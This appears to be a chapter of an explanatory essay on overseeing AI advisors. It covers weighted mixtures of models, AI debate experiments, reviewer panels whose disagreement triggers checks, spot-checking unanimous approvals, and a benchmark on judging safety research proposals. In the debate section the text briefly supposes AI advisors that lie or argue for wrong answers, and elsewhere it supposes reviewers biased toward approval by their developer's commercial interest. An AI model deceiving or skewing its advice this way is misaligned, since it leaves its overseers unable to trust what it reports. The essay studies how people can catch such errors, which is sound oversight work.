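Collina and colleagues tested how often a mixture of advisors comes close to a user's values. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt and treated each as an advisor. In one test, the advisors scored 1,000 moral scenarios, and the "user" was GPT-4.1-mini with the original prompt. In another, the advisors rated films, and the target was the average rating from real people.

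The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor on the moral scenarios, and 71% less on the films. A plain average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single advisor. If the 100 versions had erred independently, with their ratings scattered evenly around the human ones, their plain average should have been very accurate. Its failure suggests that many erred in the same direction, while the fitted weights could favour those that erred the other way.

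A third test used opinion surveys, with individual Americans as users and nine language models as advisors. The best mixture of these models, whose weights did not have to add up to 1, again matched people better than the best single model did. These tests measure average error, whereas the general condition limits the largest error over all actions and states, so a mixture can fit most questions well and still be far off on an important one.

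Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games in which the user chooses one of up to six advisors. They made up the utilities or took them from film ratings. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and usually better. In most cases, the user did significantly better with two advisors than with one.

The researchers calculated the best strategies for these games from tables of numbers instead of having language models compete, so the results support the mathematics but do not show that real developers would behave this way. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes advisors can find the equilibrium of a very complex game and that users interpret everything they learn correctly.

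### Debate before a judge

Debate makes the competition between advisors explicit. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems take turns arguing about a claim, each trying only to win, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope, as Collina and colleagues summarise it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

In early experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people written arguments for opposing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The arguments did not help them answer, even with a round of rebuttals. Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where human debaters had read a story that the judges could see only in quoted extracts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single advisor argues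 for one answer, which may be wrong.

Two studies from 2024 replaced the human debaters with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues again let the debaters read a story that the judge could not. After a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

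In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

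The models in both 2024 studies are now old, but a later experiment also supports debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), participants judged disputed factual claims more accurately after two AI systems had argued opposite sides than after consulting a single system.

Consultancy is a weak comparison for debate, however, because an advisor assigned a random answer argues for the wrong one half the time, whereas an honest advisor that had read the story would usually give the right one. The experiments therefore show that two opposed advocates are safer than one who may be on the wrong side, but not that debate beats a reliable advisor who reports what it finds. An engineer who has such an advisor may lose accuracy by making it argue.

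Debaters can also share a blind spot, like the members of any other panel, and the judge then hears nothing about the real fault.

### Assigning sides in practice

The engineer should start with a reviewer that has no assigned side and ask it for evidence for and against approval. If the bank normally approves changes, the first advocate added should argue for rejection. It should list faults, each with a test that reproduces it. The engineer should leave the advocate's probability out of the pooled figure.

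A reviewer arguing for approval is worth adding when the advocate for rejection raises objections that the engineer cannot test, so that the engineer can read the strongest reply to each one before deciding. If a reviewer's developer has a commercial interest in approvals, the bank should look for another reviewer whose developer has no such interest, or has the opposite one, because a second reviewer from the same company would probably share the bias.

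To find out whether an advocate or a debate is worth using, the engineer can compare the neutral reviewer alone, the neutral reviewer with one advocate, and a full debate on past changes, giving each the same budget. Many of those changes should be sound, so that the advocate's false alarms count against it.

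## Using disagreement to trigger checks

Diversity is more useful to an overseer who can check answers than to one who can only combine them. Suppose five reviewers look at an engineer's change, and four are mistaken. In an average or a vote, those four outweigh the one who is right. But if the engineer can test the change and recognise a real fault when someone points to it, one correct reviewer is enough, and the engineer loses only the time spent checking the others' suggestions.

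### Recognising the right answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models could not search the internet.

| Way of answering | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

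A lawyer who could always pick the right answer from the 15 answers would have missed only five questions. The majority answer was wrong on 48, partly because the weakest models' votes counted as much as the strongest models' and partly because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 98.4% is less impressive than it looks, because if 15 models had guessed blindly and independently among four options, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of questions. A right answer among the 15 helps only if someone can identify it, and a lawyer who could do that would not need the models, because the question already lists all four options.

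Real legal questions seldom come with answer choices, so a varied panel can propose an answer the lawyer would not have considered. But on questions that required written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual agreement with an expert's answer. Models whose answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct (rank correlation −0.46), so the way an answer reads is a poor guide to whether it is right. Only about half of the citations were correct, and the rest named the wrong provision or one that does not exist. Looking up the cited law is therefore a better check, although a correct citation doesn't prove that the conclusion follows from it.

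The lawyer could also use disagreement to decide what to look up. All 15 models were right on 95 of the multiple-choice questions and all were wrong on five. A lawyer who accepted only unanimous answers would have accepted at most 100, and at least 95% of those would have been correct. But the lawyer would have had to look up more than 200 others, about two-thirds of the total.

### Counting objections

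The engineer faces the same trade-off. Suppose each of five reviewers objects to 60% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, and the engineer checks a change whenever anyone objects. If the reviewers err independently, the rule catches 99% of faults, as in the earlier example of reviewers searching for faults. But all five pass a sound change with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the rule wrongly flags 23% of sound changes. If the reviewers are identical, the rule catches 60% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, as one reviewer would.

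Most of the independent panel's alarms are false when faults are rare. The table shows results for 10,000 changes, 100 of which are faulty.

| Panel and rule | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reviewers, any objection | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Independent reviewers, any objection | 99 | 2,240 | 4% |
| Independent reviewers, two or more objections | 91 | 224 | 29% |
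| Independent reviewers, three or more objections | 68 | 11 | 86% |

An engineer who investigates about 23 false alarms for every real one may soon stop investigating carefully. Requiring two objections loses eight of the 99 faults but removes 90% of the false alarms. Under that rule, the independent panel catches 50% more faults than the identical one and raises less than half as many false alarms. Independent reviewers rarely agree on a fault that doesn't exist, so diversity can reduce false alarms as well as missed faults.

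If only one of the panel's five reviewers objects, a fault is less likely than the engineer first estimated. Each objection multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60/0.05, or 12, and each reviewer who stays silent multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. One objection and four silences therefore lower the probability of a fault from 1% to about 0.4%.

If the four silent reviewers are copies of one model and the objector is a different model, the four silences count as one, and the probability of a fault rises to 4.9%. So a lone objection deserves more attention when the reviewers who disagree with it resemble each other, and an engineer who only counts objections would miss this.

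### What a check costs

Checking after any objection, instead of requiring two, adds 2,024 checks and catches about eight more faults, or roughly 260 checks per additional fault. This is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs the bank more than about 260 times as much as a check. Assuming that a check always finds the fault, the same calculation gives the cheapest rule for other costs of checks and missed faults.

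| Cost of a missed fault, in checks | Cheapest rule for the independent panel |
|---|---|
| 1.3 to 10 | Check after three or more objections |
| 10 to 260 | Check after two or more |
| 260 to 7,500 | Check after any objection |
| More than 7,500 | Check every change |

The engineer can often make each check less work instead of tolerating more missed faults. If every objection must come with a test that reproduces the fault, checking it takes seconds, so it becomes practical to check every alarm even when only 4% are real.

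A calibrated probability lets the engineer apply the same reasoning to each change separately. If a check costs c and a missed fault costs L, the engineer should check whenever the probability of a fault exceeds c/L. If the check finds only a share d of the faults, the threshold rises to c/(dL), because the check prevents less of the expected loss.

Suppose a check costs £100, a fault in the layout of a web page costs £500, and a fault in the refund code costs £100,000. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20% for the page layout or 0.1% for the refund code. When two members of the independent panel object, the chance of a fault is 9.8%, which is too low to justify checking the page layout. A single objection means a 0.4% chance, which is high enough to justify checking the refund code. A bank that always required two objections would check the page layout when it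 shouldn't and fail to check the refund code when it should.

Probabilities also preserve warnings that are lost when overseers only count objections. If reviewers object only when they think a fault is more likely than not, five reviewers who each estimate a 30% chance of a fault will raise no objections, even though each estimate is 30 times the base rate of 1%.

The threshold rule needs probabilities that distinguish riskier changes from safer ones. A calibrated advisor that puts every change at 1% would have the engineer check all of them or none. The probabilities must also be calibrated near the threshold, and an engineer with a few hundred past changes cannot tell whether a stated 0.4% should be 0.1%. For costly, rare faults, a simple rule about objections may therefore be the only one the bank can test. It also keeps the engineer from deciding case by case how seriously to take a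 dissenter, which people do inconsistently.

### Where one vote would change the verdict

If checks are expensive, the engineer might save them for close votes. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge 3,241 solutions to programming problems and took the majority's verdict. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of an outside check, which ran the first 20% of each problem's tests.

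The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. All of the gain came from the 525 solutions on which the judges had split four to three, because one changed vote cannot overturn a wider majority. Accuracy on those solutions rose by 11.2 percentage points. Running the check only on them therefore gave the same result with a sixth as many checks. The same number of checks on randomly chosen solutions raised accuracy only to 82.7%.

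The panel's effective number of advisors barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57. An engineer who looked only at that number would have concluded the check was useless.

The check produced no gain on other votes because it was given only a single vote. The panel was still sometimes wrong there, and 370 of its 569 errors had majorities of five or more. If the check's result replaces the panel's verdict everywhere, accuracy rises to 87.6%, slightly better than the best single judge (87.2%) and better than any rule that kept the panel. Checking still helps most on close votes. Replacing the verdict corrects a net 103 of the 525 close votes, or one for every five checks, but only 64 of the other 2,716, or one for every 42. Shu's check took 49 milliseconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for one judge's opinion, so there was no reason to limit its use.

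Accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting sound code and accepting faulty code, but a bank would not consider these errors equally bad. Shu reports how often the panel made each error, and those rates imply roughly the following numbers.

| Type of error | Panel | Check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code rejected, close votes | 140 | 0 |
| Sound code rejected, wider majorities | 165 | 0 |
| Faulty code accepted, close votes | 60 | 95 |
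| Faulty code accepted, wider majorities | 205 | 305 |

The check never rejected a solution that passed the full set of tests, but it accepted every solution whose faults lay outside the tests it ran. It did better than the panel only because it accepted sound code that the panel rejected, and it let through about 400 faulty solutions, compared with the panel's 265. An engineer should therefore let a failed test overrule a panel that approves a change, but let a passed test cancel an objection only if the test covers the fault that the objector described.

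The last row of the table also shows a limit of checking only close votes. About three-quarters of the faulty solutions the panel accepted had the support of at least five of the seven judges.

### When to spot-check unanimity

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake when every advisor gives the same wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the MNLI test, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A rule based on disagreement would have flagged 22 of the 51, because the judges gave different wrong answers. It would have missed the other 29, which were the unanimous wrong answers mentioned earlier.

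The engineer needs to check a random sample of unanimous approvals to find out how often this happens. In the earlier example, about one in 7,500 unanimously approved changes is faulty if the five reviewers err independently, and about one in 240 if they are identical. The engineer cannot tell from the approvals alone which case applies. If thorough checks of about 700 randomly chosen approvals find no faults, the engineer can rule out the higher rate with roughly 95% confidence.

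The sample also keeps the panel's record unbiased. If the engineer checks only disputed changes, every fault in the record will be one that somebody objected to, and the record will include no faults that all the reviewers missed. Any recalibration fitted to that record will make unanimous approvals look safer than they are.

A small bank cannot run 700 thorough checks, so it should concentrate them where shared mistakes are most likely or would do the most damage. The engineer should be most suspicious of unanimous approval when the reviewers come from one developer, when they have all read the same summary of the change, or when a related model wrote the code. The engineer should also be suspicious when the change is unlike those used to test the panel. The engineer might check one in ten unanimous approvals of these kinds and one in a hundred of the rest, choosing at random within each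 group and weighting the results to account for the different rates.

Overseers can use the mistakes found in the sample to decide what to check later. In Kohli's study, about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine judges missed reported a contradiction where people saw none. An overseer who noticed that pattern could check unanimous verdicts of "contradiction" more often than other unanimous verdicts.

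### Judging safety research, where checks are weak

Some questions cannot be checked with a test. For example, a laboratory that wants AI systems to help with safety research must decide which projects to fund, and it may take months to find out whether a project was worth doing, if anyone ever does.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models make such choices. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals, which ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model is right if it prefers the proposal that researcher scored higher.

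The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model scored in that range. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Using disagreement to trigger checks would be almost useless here. If five advisors each chose the better proposal 60% of the time, independently, they would disagree on 91% of pairs, so the overseer would have to check nearly everything. Their majority would be right 68% of the time, well short of the researchers. Real models would probably do worse because they share biases. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised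 their accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. In such a case, changing what every advisor sees may help more than adding another advisor.

The human check is weak too. The 77% measures agreement between researchers, and researchers who follow the same mistaken trend will agree without being right. Anthropic acknowledges that human judgment has to substitute for the truth on such tasks, so the benchmark keeps only cases where people tend to agree. Before this filtering, researchers who compared proposals for the same question agreed with colleagues from the other discussion pair 53% of the time before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. An overseer who sends a disputed proposal to one researcher should therefore ask how confident that researcher is, and treat a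 hesitant verdict as almost uninformative.

Both the researchers and the models might judge better with more time. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter points out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web.

Disagreement is still useful if the overseer asks what caused it. Baig and colleagues classified the causes in recordings of the researchers' discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. These cases make up about a third of the total, and someone can settle them by rereading the proposal, asking its author or searching the literature. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from weighing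 importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

Some disputes about facts can be settled by experiment, and models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models worked on eight fixed research problems and could design experiments, read the results and try again. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing for experiments. The estimated reduction was a factor of 2.3, but this is imprecise (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different skills, so feedback may not explain all of the difference in performance between them.

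When advisors disagree about which proposal to fund, the overseer can ask each one what result would change its recommendation, then pay for a small pilot study to test for that result. For example, if they disagree about whether a technique works on larger models, a week of experiments may settle it. A pilot won't show whether the problem is important enough to work on, so the overseer should ask several researchers who know the area to judge that before telling them what the advisors chose.
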